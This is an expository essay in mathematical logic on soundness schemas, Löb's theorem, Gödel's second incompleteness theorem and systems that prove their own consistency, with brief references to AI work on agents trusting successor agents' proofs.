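# Soundness schemas and self-trust: when a reasoner can prove that a system's proofs imply truth

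## What does it mean to say that a system's proofs imply truth?

A soundness schema for a formal system consists of the sentences "if the system proves φ, then φ", for every sentence φ in the system's language. Logicians usually call such schemas reflection principles. Rosser and Turing introduced them in the 1930s (Nogina 2014, *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*). Someone who could establish a system's schema could use its results without going through the proofs. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of ordinary strength cannot prove its own soundness schema. Philosophers have since argued over whether accepting a system commits a person to its soundness anyway. Some researchers in artificial intelligence have run into the same limit when asking how a program could justify relying on another program that reasons as it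 does.

Suppose a machine checks proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It prints "proved: φ", where φ is some sentence about numbers, but doesn't show the proof. A reader needs two beliefs to conclude φ. The first is that the machine works as designed, so a PA proof of φ exists. The second is that if a PA proof of φ exists, then φ. Good engineering can support the first belief but not the second, which is an instance of the soundness schema.

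If the machine instead provides the proof, the reader can repeat it step by step and so derive φ from the axioms. The reader must accept the axioms and rules used in that proof, but needs no general opinion about what PA can prove.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) draws the same contrast with two machines. A machine M, which may act once it has verified a sentence A, builds an assistant M′ that reasons in the same system as M and raises an alert when it proves A. From the alert, M can conclude only that A is provable. Without the soundness schema, M cannot infer A from this, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although the outcome of the check is certain in advance. Fetching the proof may even be impossible, because, as Weaver points out, it could be astronomically long even though the proof that it exists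 is short.

### Proofs as numbers

A formal system is a language with axioms and rules that let a computer check whether a given text is a proof. The language of PA has symbols for zero, the next number after a given one (S, so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0), addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical vocabulary. A few axioms give the basic rules of arithmetic, such as x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The rest are instances of induction: for each formula φ(x), if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(x) holds for every x. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... form the standard model of these axioms, written N, and "true" without qualification means true in N.

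PA's language has no words for sentences or proofs, so any claim about proofs has to be encoded as a claim about numbers. In one such code, the symbol 0 has the number 1, S has 2 and = has 3. The false sentence 0 = S0 then becomes the list 1, 3, 2, 1. Kurt Gödel's method turns this list into a single number by using the entries as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3³ × 5² × 7¹ = 9450. Factorising 9450 gives back the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it becomes a list of numbers, which the same method turns into one very large number.

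With this coding in place, "p is a proof of φ in T" becomes a relation between two numbers, Prf_T(p, φ). The relation is decidable because a computer can decode p, check whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and always reach a yes or a no. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, gives the standard definition of the provability formula □_T φ as ∃p Prf_T(p, φ), meaning that some number codes a proof of φ in T. The formula sets no limit on the size of p, so a search for a proof will end if there is one and otherwise run forever.

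A small example shows that φ and □_T φ differ in both meaning and proof. PA proves 1+1=2 by the calculation S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which uses the two addition axioms above. This is a fact about 1 and 2. The sentence □_PA(1+1=2) means that some natural number codes a PA derivation of 1+1=2. PA proves this as well, by naming such a number and checking it in a long calculation. A reasoner who had proved only □_PA(1+1=2) would need the implication □_PA(1+1=2) → 1+1=2 to conclude that 1+1=2. PA proves this implication trivially, because it already proves 1+1=2.

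### A proof in hand and a proof unseen

Nogina's paper formalizes the contrast between the two kinds of trust. For any particular number p and any sentence φ, PA proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". If p is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If p is not a proof of φ, a finite calculation shows this, and PA can reproduce the calculation. The conditional then follows because its first half is false.

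To trust a proof of φ that we have not seen, we need the sentence □_PA φ → φ. It is logically equivalent to ∀p(Prf_PA(p, φ) → φ), that is, for every p, if p is a proof of φ, then φ. PA proves this for each particular p, but for many φ it does not prove the general statement. The separate proofs have no common pattern to generalise from, since some derive φ and the others verify that p is not a proof of φ.

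In an intermediate case, the reasoner has a text u and a report that PA proves "u is a proof of φ", but no time to read u. Nogina shows that the principle allowing the reasoner to conclude φ from such reports is equivalent to the consistency of PA. To see that consistency is sufficient, suppose u were not a proof of φ. PA would then prove that it was not, contradicting the reported theorem. So if PA is consistent, u is a proof of φ, and φ follows as before. Consistency is not sufficient if the reasoner has only a report that some proof exists, without the text.

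### Consistency and soundness

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Because a contradiction implies every sentence, a system that does not prove 0=1 is consistent. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) therefore defines the consistency statement, Con(T), as ¬□_T(0=1). Every sound system is consistent, since 0=1 is false, but some consistent systems prove false sentences.

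A consistent system can prove false statements. Let S be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which asserts that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then so is S, because a contradiction in S would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA alone, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. But S proves ¬Con(PA), which is false because no natural number codes a PA proof of 0=1.

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, calls this a silly example, and S is an unreasonable system to adopt, but it shows that a consistent system can prove something false. S proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0=1, but it also proves of each particular number 0, 1, 2, ... that it does not code such a proof. No finite selection of these theorems yields a contradiction, and a proof can use only finitely many of them, so no proof can derive a contradiction from them. S is wrong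 as a theory of the ordinary numbers, though Halbach allows that one might perhaps correctly accept it as a description of some nonstandard model, a structure that satisfies the axioms of PA but contains extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2, and so on.

### Four statements of soundness

Halbach lists four candidate ways to express in arithmetic that a system T is trustworthy. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, gives the same four in the same order.

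| Statement | Usual name in logic | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency statement, Con(T) | Consistency | ¬□_T(0=1) |
| Soundness schema | Local reflection | □_T φ → φ, for each sentence φ |
| Uniform soundness schema | Uniform reflection | ∀x(□_T φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) |
| Global soundness | Global reflection | Every sentence provable in T is true |

In the third row, □_T φ(x) means that T proves the sentence formed by putting the numeral for x into φ. When x is 7, it means that T proves φ(7).

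Consistency is one instance of the soundness schema. When φ is 0=1, the instance is □_T(0=1) → 0=1. Arithmetic refutes 0=1, so the conditional can hold only if T does not prove 0=1, which is what Con(T) states.

Conversely, consistency implies part of the schema. Suppose that T contains basic arithmetic and proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation would confirm it. T would prove that too and so contradict itself. So if T is consistent, any universal claim it proves is true, provided a computer can check each instance. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* states that Con(T) is equivalent to the soundness schema, and also to the uniform one, when φ is restricted to simple universal sentences. Consistency would not guarantee that T was right if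 it instead proved Goldbach's conjecture false, because that theorem asserts that a certain number exists. S, for example, is consistent but proves the false existence claim ¬Con(PA), so its soundness schema fails when φ is that sentence.

### Why soundness comes as a schema

The natural way to state soundness is the single sentence in the last row of the table, which uses the word "true". Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, whose 1968 paper Halbach quotes at length, took this to be the intended principle and explained why a system cannot state it about itself. Stating it requires a truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of the language, and Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula in the same language does.

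Tarski argued by supposing that some formula True(x) of arithmetic defines truth, so that True(φ) ↔ φ holds for every sentence φ, with the code of φ in place of x. Gödel's diagonal construction takes any formula about codes and produces a sentence equivalent to that formula applied to the sentence's own code. Applying it to "not True(x)" gives a sentence λ for which λ ↔ ¬True(λ) holds. By assumption True(λ) ↔ λ also holds, so λ is equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible. Applying the construction to "not provable in T" gives Gödel's sentence, which leads to no contradiction. That sentence is true but unprovable if T is consistent, so provability and truth do not coincide even for a sound system.

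Arithmetic can define truth for limited classes of its own sentences. Kolmakov recalls that for each fixed number n, there is a formula that defines truth for sentences with at most n alternations of "for all" and "there is" at the front. A single statement can then express soundness for that class. But each class needs its own formula, and by Tarski's theorem no formula works for all of them.

The schema avoids the problem by doing without a truth predicate. In □_T φ → φ, φ appears on the left through its code, as an object with a proof, and on the right as the sentence itself. Kreisel and Lévy called the principle "local" for this reason, in contrast with the global one. But soundness then becomes an infinite list of sentences, and a reasoner may accept every one of them and still have no sentence in the language to express that they all hold.

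Adding a new symbol for truth, which applies to sentences of the old language, lets us state global soundness. What global soundness implies depends on the axioms for the new symbol. If they include True(φ) ↔ φ for each sentence φ separately, global soundness implies every instance of the soundness schema, because □_T φ implies True(φ), which implies φ. If they include True(φ(x)) ↔ φ(x) for all x at once, it implies the uniform schema. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) also derives every instance of the uniform schema from global soundness once the truth predicate meets minimal conditions. Halbach concludes that calling global soundness the full statement of soundness doesn't help much, since someone still has to define truth or choose axioms for it. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep considering the two schemas even when a truth predicate is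 available.

### What the uniform schema adds

Suppose that T proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for some formula φ(x). The soundness schema has an instance for each of these sentences, so a reasoner who knows that T proves φ(7) can use the relevant instance to conclude φ(7). But a reasoner who knows only the general fact, ∀x □_T φ(x), cannot reach ∀x φ(x) this way, because that would take infinitely many instances and a proof can use only finitely many. The uniform schema puts the variable inside a single instance, which covers all the cases together. Kolmakov notes that if x can take only the standard values 0, 1, 2, ..., the uniform schema reduces to the ordinary one.

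Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that over PA the uniform schema is equivalent to another list of sentences, one for each formula φ(x):

∀x □_T φ(x) → ∀x φ(x)

In Feferman's form, the principle is that if every instance of a formula is provable, then every instance holds. This follows immediately from the uniform schema, which makes each provable instance true. For the converse, Kolmakov uses a fact known as small reflection, which is the earlier argument about a proof in hand, carried out inside arithmetic: for all numbers x and p, T proves "if p is a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". Since every instance of that conditional is provable, every instance holds by Feferman's form, and this is the uniform schema. The principle in Feferman's form is just the step from "each" to "all" that separated the proof in hand from the unseen one.

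Weaver gives an example in which a theory can prove the premise but not the conclusion. Let φ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0=1 in T", where T contains PA. T can prove that every instance of φ(x) is provable in T by considering two cases. If x codes no such proof, a calculation confirms this, so T proves φ(x). If x does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(x). So T proves ∀x □_T φ(x). But ∀x φ(x) is Con(T), which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

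Schmerl's *Iterated reflection principles and the ω-rule* compares the uniform schema with a rule that derives ∀x φ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... Replacing induction with this rule makes PA complete, so every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable. But proofs then become infinite, and no computer can check them. The uniform schema keeps proofs finite by replacing the infinitely many premises with the single premise that all of them are provable.

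Because of this likeness, Halbach doubts whether the uniform schema is a statement of soundness at all, since it seems to add an inference about infinitely many cases to the claim that provable sentences are true. His doubt is some reason not to define soundness by the schema, but no reason to think the schema could fail for a sound system. If every provable sentence is true, then for any number n, φ(n) is true if T proves it. Logicians also have technical reasons to prefer the uniform schema to the local one. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes it as the better-behaved notion, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount that Turing extended systems by repeatedly adding the local schema, which Feferman later replaced with the uniform one.

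In the literature on reasoning agents, "soundness schema" usually means the uniform one. Weaver's version has free variables because an agent may be allowed to act only on a condition of the form "for all n, φ(n)", and a separate line of the schema for each n is never enough for it to act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, study agents that approve the construction of other agents much like themselves. Weaver reports their question of whether some system could prove ∀n φ(n) whenever it proves that every instance is provable, and his example with Con(T) shows that no consistent system containing PA can.

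## Why can a system not prove its own soundness schema?

T's consistency statement, Con(T), is one instance of its soundness schema, so a system that proves its own schema also proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for consistent systems of ordinary strength. Gödel drew this conclusion in a 1933 paper, in a passage that *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) quotes in full. But his remark relies on the second theorem, which needs its own proof, and concerns only one instance of the schema. Another argument shows in a few lines, without the second theorem, that a consistent system cannot prove its full schema, and Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances a system can prove.

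### A contradiction from one sentence

The short argument is Halbach's. T is fixed throughout, so □φ is short for □_T φ. Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence γ for which T proves γ ↔ ¬□γ, so γ is equivalent to its own unprovability. The argument uses only one other fact about □, that if T proves a sentence φ, then T also proves □φ. Now suppose that T proves every instance of its soundness schema.

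| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ ↔ ¬□γ | Diagonal construction |
| 2 | □γ → ¬γ | Line 1 |
| 3 | □γ → γ | Soundness schema for γ |
| 4 | ¬□γ | Lines 2 and 3: □γ implies a contradiction |
| 5 | γ | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □γ | T has just proved γ |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent. Halbach assumes only that T has computable axioms and includes the arithmetic of Robinson's system Q, which is roughly PA without induction.

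The argument uses the schema only once, for γ, a sentence logicians constructed for the purpose. Löb's theorem shows that T cannot avoid the problem by leaving out a few strange sentences like γ and proving the schema just for the sentences that people care about.

### Henkin's question

The opposite of γ is a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves H or H is independent of T. Gödel's argument doesn't settle the question, because neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction.

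Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He accepted any formula that T proves of exactly the provable sentences. Halbach and Visser explain his point with a simpler example that Henkin suggested. Let t be the code of the sentence "t ≠ t, and t is provable", and let the formula "x ≠ t, and x is provable" express provability. The formula excludes only the sentence with code t. T refutes that sentence, so if T is consistent, the formula still applies to exactly the provable sentences. With this formula, the sentence with code t expresses its own provability, even though T refutes it. Henkin objected, in a review, that the formula expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even though it applies to the same sentences.

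Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, took the standard formula and showed that T proves H. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A referee suggested the general theorem, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. In its general form, Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's question is then easy. T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, so it proves H.

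### The derivability conditions

Löb did not try to define what it takes for a formula to express provability. He listed properties of the standard formula and used only those. Four of his five conditions came from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Halbach and Visser note that three conditions are enough:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
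- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify by a finite calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and T can prove that this operation on codes always works.

D3 is the hard condition to prove. It resembles D1, but it is a theorem of T rather than a fact about T, so proving it requires carrying out the reasoning behind D1 inside T, for a proof whose code is unspecified. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) obtains D3 by formalising a more general result, that T proves every true statement that some number passes a given mechanical check. □φ is a statement of this kind. PA has enough induction to carry out this formalisation.

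These conditions are not enough to define provability. Halbach and Visser point out that the formula x = x satisfies all three, though nobody would take it to mean "x is provable". This does not affect Löb's theorem, which only requires every reasonable provability formula to meet the conditions. Kreisel's modified formula violates D2.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal construction to "if x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

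| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | Diagonal construction |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | One half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1 applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2 applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | D2 |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 8 | □L → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | The supposition |
| 10 | □L → φ | Lines 8 and 9 |
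| 11 | L | Lines 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □L | D1 applied to line 11 |
| 13 | φ | Lines 10 and 12 |

The first eight lines hold for any φ at all, true or false. The supposition enters only at line 9.

A paradox at the end of Löb's paper illustrates the idea. Take any sentence A, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then the condition in B is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever sentence A is.

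L is the same sentence with provability in place of truth, which normally blocks the paradox. Assuming that L is provable, we get only that φ is provable (line 8), not that φ holds. To continue, T must infer φ from □φ, which the soundness schema for φ allows. A system that can take this step for φ therefore proves φ, so a system that can take it for every sentence proves every sentence.

### Which instances can a system prove?

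If T proves φ, then T trivially proves □φ → φ, since a conditional with a provable conclusion is provable. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) therefore describes the theorem as a limit on proofs of soundness: a consistent system can prove its soundness only for sentences that it proves, and never as a general property.

Three examples show how this works for PA, assuming it is consistent. PA proves 2+2=4 by calculation, so it also proves □(2+2=4) → 2+2=4. PA does not prove 0=1, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove □(0=1) → 0=1. PA does not prove γ either, because it would then prove both □γ, by D1, and ¬□γ, which follows from γ. So PA cannot prove □γ → γ. This also follows without Löb's theorem, because □γ → γ is equivalent to γ. If γ failed, □γ would hold, and the instance would then give γ.

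Goldbach's conjecture is a more typical example, because nobody knows whether PA proves it. Suppose someone found a PA proof that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture holds. The steps in the table above would turn that proof into a PA proof of the conjecture itself, even if nobody had found one before. So a reader who works in PA and is waiting for a machine to print "proved: φ" can't prove □φ → φ in advance unless they can already prove φ without the machine.

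### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0=1. The schema's instance for 0=1 is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0=1. Therefore, a consistent T that meets the three conditions does not prove Con(T).

Textbooks often prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem before Löb's theorem, but *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that either order works. To derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when adding ¬φ produces no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

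I find this second route less magical than the sentence L, though it hides the same diagonal construction inside Gödel's theorem.

### Löb's axiom and provability logic

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. When φ is 0=1, T therefore proves "if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent". A reasoner who works in T can thus recognize this limit.

Logicians took this formula as the main axiom of provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters for arbitrary sentences, the logical connectives and □. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences and reading □ as "PA proves". A computer can decide whether GL proves a formula,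 so it can decide whether PA proves every instance of a self-trust principle written in this language.

If PA is sound, it cannot prove even some very weak principles, such as □□φ → □φ, the principle that whatever is provably provable is provable. If PA proved this when φ is 0=1, Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □(0=1), would give a PA proof of □(0=1). But if PA is sound, it is also consistent, so □(0=1) is false and PA cannot prove it.

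The argument also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* notes that Löb's theorem holds for knowledge if knowledge meets the corresponding conditions. Yet standard logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever one knows is true. They stay consistent because their languages provide no way to construct a sentence like L.

### From each case to every case

Löb's theorem concerns the conditional □φ → φ. A reasoner might instead use a weaker rule that lets it conclude φ once it has proved □φ. If PA is sound, adding this rule to PA yields no new theorems, because whenever PA proves □φ, a PA proof of φ exists.

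The matching rule for general statements would let a system S conclude ∀n A(n) once it had proved ∀n □A(n). Weaver uses the consistency statement to show that no consistent extension of PA with computable axioms is already closed under this rule. In the example, A(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in S. S proves that every A(n) is provable, because either n codes no such proof, which S can confirm by calculation, or S is inconsistent and proves everything. But ∀n A(n) is Con(S), which a consistent S cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Weaver credits the argument to Feferman's 1962 paper *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*.

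Sergei Artemov argues that a proof that every case is provable should count as a proof of consistency. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) describes a computable function s, called a selector, for which PA proves that for each x, s(x) codes a PA proof of "x does not contain a contradiction". Given a derivation, the selector uses a truth definition that covers sentences as complex as those in the derivation, and shows that every line is true by that definition while 0=1 is not. It does not rely on the two cases above. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) explains that derivations have to be handled one at a time because the usual argument appeals to truth in the standard model for all sentences at once, which PA cannot formalise.

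*Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) supports Artemov's reading by noting that mathematicians commonly say PA proves the least number principle, which is also an infinite list of sentences. The comparison is fair, but Con(PA), as a single sentence, remains unprovable in PA, so a reasoner who needs the general statement still lacks it. The existence of a selector is also weak evidence that a system deserves trust, because Weaver's two cases supply one for any extension of PA, including PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA). That system would then prove its own consistency in Artemov's sense while proving that it is inconsistent.

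### What the theorem does not rule out

Löb's theorem does not show that T is unsound. If PA is sound, every instance of its soundness schema is true, but PA fails to prove most of them. The theorem applies only when PA *proves* □φ → φ, so the truth of the conditional is not enough. It is therefore a mistake to argue that, because PA's soundness makes □φ → φ true for every φ, PA proves every φ.

The theorem also does not stop a reasoner working in T from checking a proof that someone provides and using its conclusion. The limit applies only to proofs that the reasoner has not seen.

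Another system can also prove T's soundness schema. The simplest example is T with the schema added as new axioms. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because □ in those axioms refers to proofs in T, not to proofs in the enlarged system. The enlarged system still cannot prove its own soundness schema, where □ refers to its own proofs.

### What the proofs assume

The first assumption is that a computer can recognise T's axioms. Feferman notes that it is equivalent to require only that a computer can list them. Without some such requirement, T's axioms could be all the true sentences of arithmetic. Arithmetic would then have no provability formula for T, because a formula that picked out T's theorems would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

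T must also contain enough arithmetic to construct γ or L and to satisfy the conditions on □. PA has far more than enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Solovay's result also holds for systems that have induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, provided these systems prove that 2ˣ exists for every x and prove no false existence claims of the simplest kind.

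Finally, □ must be a standard provability formula, not just any formula that is true of exactly the provable sentences. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) gives Rosser provability as an example of the difference. A sentence is Rosser provable if it has a proof and no proof with an equal or smaller code refutes it. In a consistent system, the Rosser provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. Yet T can prove that 0=1 is not Rosser provable. T has a proof of ¬(0=1) with some code p, so only a proof of 0=1 with a code smaller than p could make 0=1 Rosser provable, and T can check one by one that none of those finitely many numbers codes such a proof.

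The wording of the consistency statement can also matter. Gödel's original version was "some sentence is unprovable", and *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) shows that D1, D2 and D3 alone do not guarantee that T cannot prove this version. With the standard provability formula, this version is equivalent in T to "no contradiction is provable", because T can prove that a contradiction implies every sentence.

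None of the proofs assumes that T is sound. Löb's theorem also holds for PA plus ¬Con(PA), which proves a false sentence about its own proofs.

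## Which systems escape the limit, and at what cost?

Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem assume that a system contains enough arithmetic and that □ satisfies D1, D2 and D3. A system that violates one of these assumptions may be able to prove its own consistency, and logicians have built several that do. But the short argument with the sentence γ used only the diagonal construction and D1 (if T proves φ, then T proves □φ), so it applies to any formula that satisfies D1, whatever the formula means. Giving up D2 or D3 may therefore recover the consistency statement, and perhaps some other instances of the soundness schema, but never the whole schema.

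### Arithmetic in which numbers may run out

Dan Willard began publishing on self-verifying systems in 1993. His systems take subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication, because subtraction and division never produce a number larger than the ones they start from. The systems can still express facts about sums and products, since x + y = z can be stated in terms of z − y. They can also include every simple universal theorem of PA, such as "if x × y = z, then y × x = z". But they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

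Willard then adds an axiom stating that no proof from the other axioms together with this one ends in 0=1. The diagonal construction lets the axiom refer to itself. The system can now prove its own consistency in one line. Anyone could add the same kind of axiom to PA, but the result would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent. The one-line proof is therefore no evidence that a system is consistent. Willard proved separately, using ordinary mathematics outside the system, that the weaker systems stay consistent when they include the axiom.

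The weakness matters because Gödel's argument needs large numbers to exist. Suppose proofs are coded as strings of digits. Joining a 100-digit proof to an 80-digit proof gives a 180-digit number, about the size of the product of the two codes. A system that can't prove that products exist can't prove that the joined proof exists, so the usual proof of D2 fails. The usual proof of D3 also fails, because a proof that p codes a proof is normally much longer than p.

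This is not quite enough to escape, because a system can sometimes define a smaller class of numbers in which sums and products do exist, and Gödel's argument can be carried out there. Robert Solovay showed that this works for ordinary proofs whenever a system proves that every number has a successor and proves the usual properties of sums and products. Willard's 2001 paper *Self-Verifying Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and the Tangibility Principle* therefore presents two kinds of system. One kind proves that sums always exist, but verifies only that no semantic tableau proof ends in a contradiction. A tableau proof breaks a sentence into its parts and uses no lemmas, so it can be enormously longer than an ordinary proof of the same theorem. The other kind verifies the consistency of ordinary proofs, but does not prove that sums always exist, or even that every number has a successor.

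Multiplication is too strong even for systems that use tableau proofs. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has more than a thousand. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore establish that there are numbers big enough to code far longer proofs. Willard (2011) reports in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that two of his tableau systems would collapse if they assumed that products always exist.

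Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, presents a theory that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs, without an axiom made for that purpose. The theory proves that each particular hereditarily finite set exists (a finite set whose members are finite, whose members' members are finite, and so on). These sets include codes for all the numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Yet any finite selection of the theory's axioms has a finite model. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the theory can't prove that every number has a successor, which is false in a finite model.

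In this way the theory avoids Pavel Pudlák's strong version of Gödel's theorem, which covers every consistent theory that interprets Robinson's Q. Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that D3 may fail for Q, so the failure of D3 does not by itself let a system prove its own consistency.

Pakhomov's proof uses elementary arithmetic, a fragment of PA that proves that 2ˣ exists for every x but does not prove the same for a tower of x twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). He shows that the set theory proves a simple universal sentence exactly when elementary arithmetic proves it for every x for which the tower exists. If such an x codes a proof in the set theory, the tower is large enough to build a finite model of the axioms used in that proof. No model satisfies a contradiction, so the proof cannot derive one.

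Someone who reasoned only in one of these systems couldn't prove some basic facts of arithmetic. If the system doesn't prove that every number has a successor, the reasoner can't prove that there is no largest number, and so can't prove Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. If it proves that any two numbers have a sum but not that they have a product, the reasoner can't prove that every number has a square. The reasoner can prove that the system is consistent, but less follows from this than usual. In PA, consistency implies that every provable universal claim is true, because a counterexample would yield a calculation that refutes the claim. A system that can't prove that large numbers exist may be unable to prove that a code for this calculation exists. Willard's 2001 paper states that his systems do not prove their soundness schema, only an approximation to it.

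### Formulas that resemble provability

PA can keep all its arithmetic and still prove something that looks like its own consistency if we change the formula for provability. The simplest case, which Grobner mentions, is "x is provable and x is not the sentence 0=1". PA easily proves that 0=1 does not satisfy this formula, but D2 fails. PA proves that 0=2 → 0=1 is provable in the new sense, so if D2 held, PA would prove that if 0=2 is provable in the new sense, then so is 0=1. Since PA proves that 0=1 is not provable in the new sense, it would also prove that 0=2 is unprovable. That is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

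Rosser provability, which requires a proof of φ that comes before any proof of ¬φ, is a subtler example. PA proves that 0=1 is not Rosser provable. If PA is consistent, D1 holds, so D2 or D3 must fail, because Gödel's theorem would otherwise rule out such a proof. Which one fails depends on how we number the proofs. In 1990 Toshiyasu Arai constructed Rosser formulas that satisfy D2 and others that satisfy D3. D2 is doubtful because, when φ → ψ and φ are both Rosser provable, joining their proofs gives a proof of ψ, but PA can't prove that there is no earlier proof of ¬ψ.

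The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck gave a good reason to think that Rosser consistency is no grounds for trusting a system, in a message quoted in Artemov (2019), *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. Robinson's Q proves the Rosser consistency of many *inconsistent* theories, because it is enough that the first proof of 0≠1 comes before the first proof of 0=1.

Feferman's 1960 paper *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* changes the description of the axioms but keeps the definition of a proof. It lists the axioms of PA in order and calls an axiom admissible if it and all the earlier ones are jointly consistent. "Provable" then means provable from admissible axioms. If PA is consistent, every axiom is admissible, so exactly the same sentences are provable as before. But PA can now prove that no contradiction is provable, because a proof of a contradiction would use finitely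 many admissible axioms, and the last of these in the list would be admissible only if it and all the earlier ones were consistent.

D1 holds for Feferman's formula because PA proves the consistency of each finite part of itself, so it can prove that each particular axiom is admissible. D2 holds because joining two proofs from admissible axioms gives another such proof. So D3 must fail. Proving D3 would require PA to prove that the axioms in an unspecified proof are admissible, and no finite calculation can confirm this, because consistency is a claim about infinitely many proofs.

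If we add 0=1 to the list of axioms, the same argument still proves that no contradiction follows from the admissible axioms, because the new description excludes 0=1 and everything after it. The theorem is true, but it concerns only whatever consistent part the list begins with, so its drawback is that it doesn't tell us whether we can rely on the whole list.

### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov keeps PA and its standard provability formula but disputes what a proof of consistency has to establish. His selector, described earlier, takes each number x and computes a PA proof that x does not code a derivation of 0=1. PA also proves that the selector always succeeds.

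*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* discusses an example from a question Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021. The theory U is the union of all the finite stages of a sequence that starts with PA and adds the current stage's consistency statement at each step. Any derivation in U belongs to some stage n. The consistency of stage n is an axiom of U, so U proves that the derivation does not end in 0=1. This procedure works for every derivation in U, but U can't prove Con(U). Vardi asked what was wrong with treating the procedure as a proof of U's consistency in U, and Artemov answered that nothing was wrong with it.

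In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) treats the consistency of PA as an infinite series of claims: 0 does not code a derivation of 0=1, 1 does not, and so on. PA proves each claim, but Con(PA), which combines them into one sentence, is strictly stronger in PA than the series. *Provability of Consistency* accordingly accepts Gödel's theorem, but calls the conclusion that PA can't prove its consistency a "strengthening fallacy".

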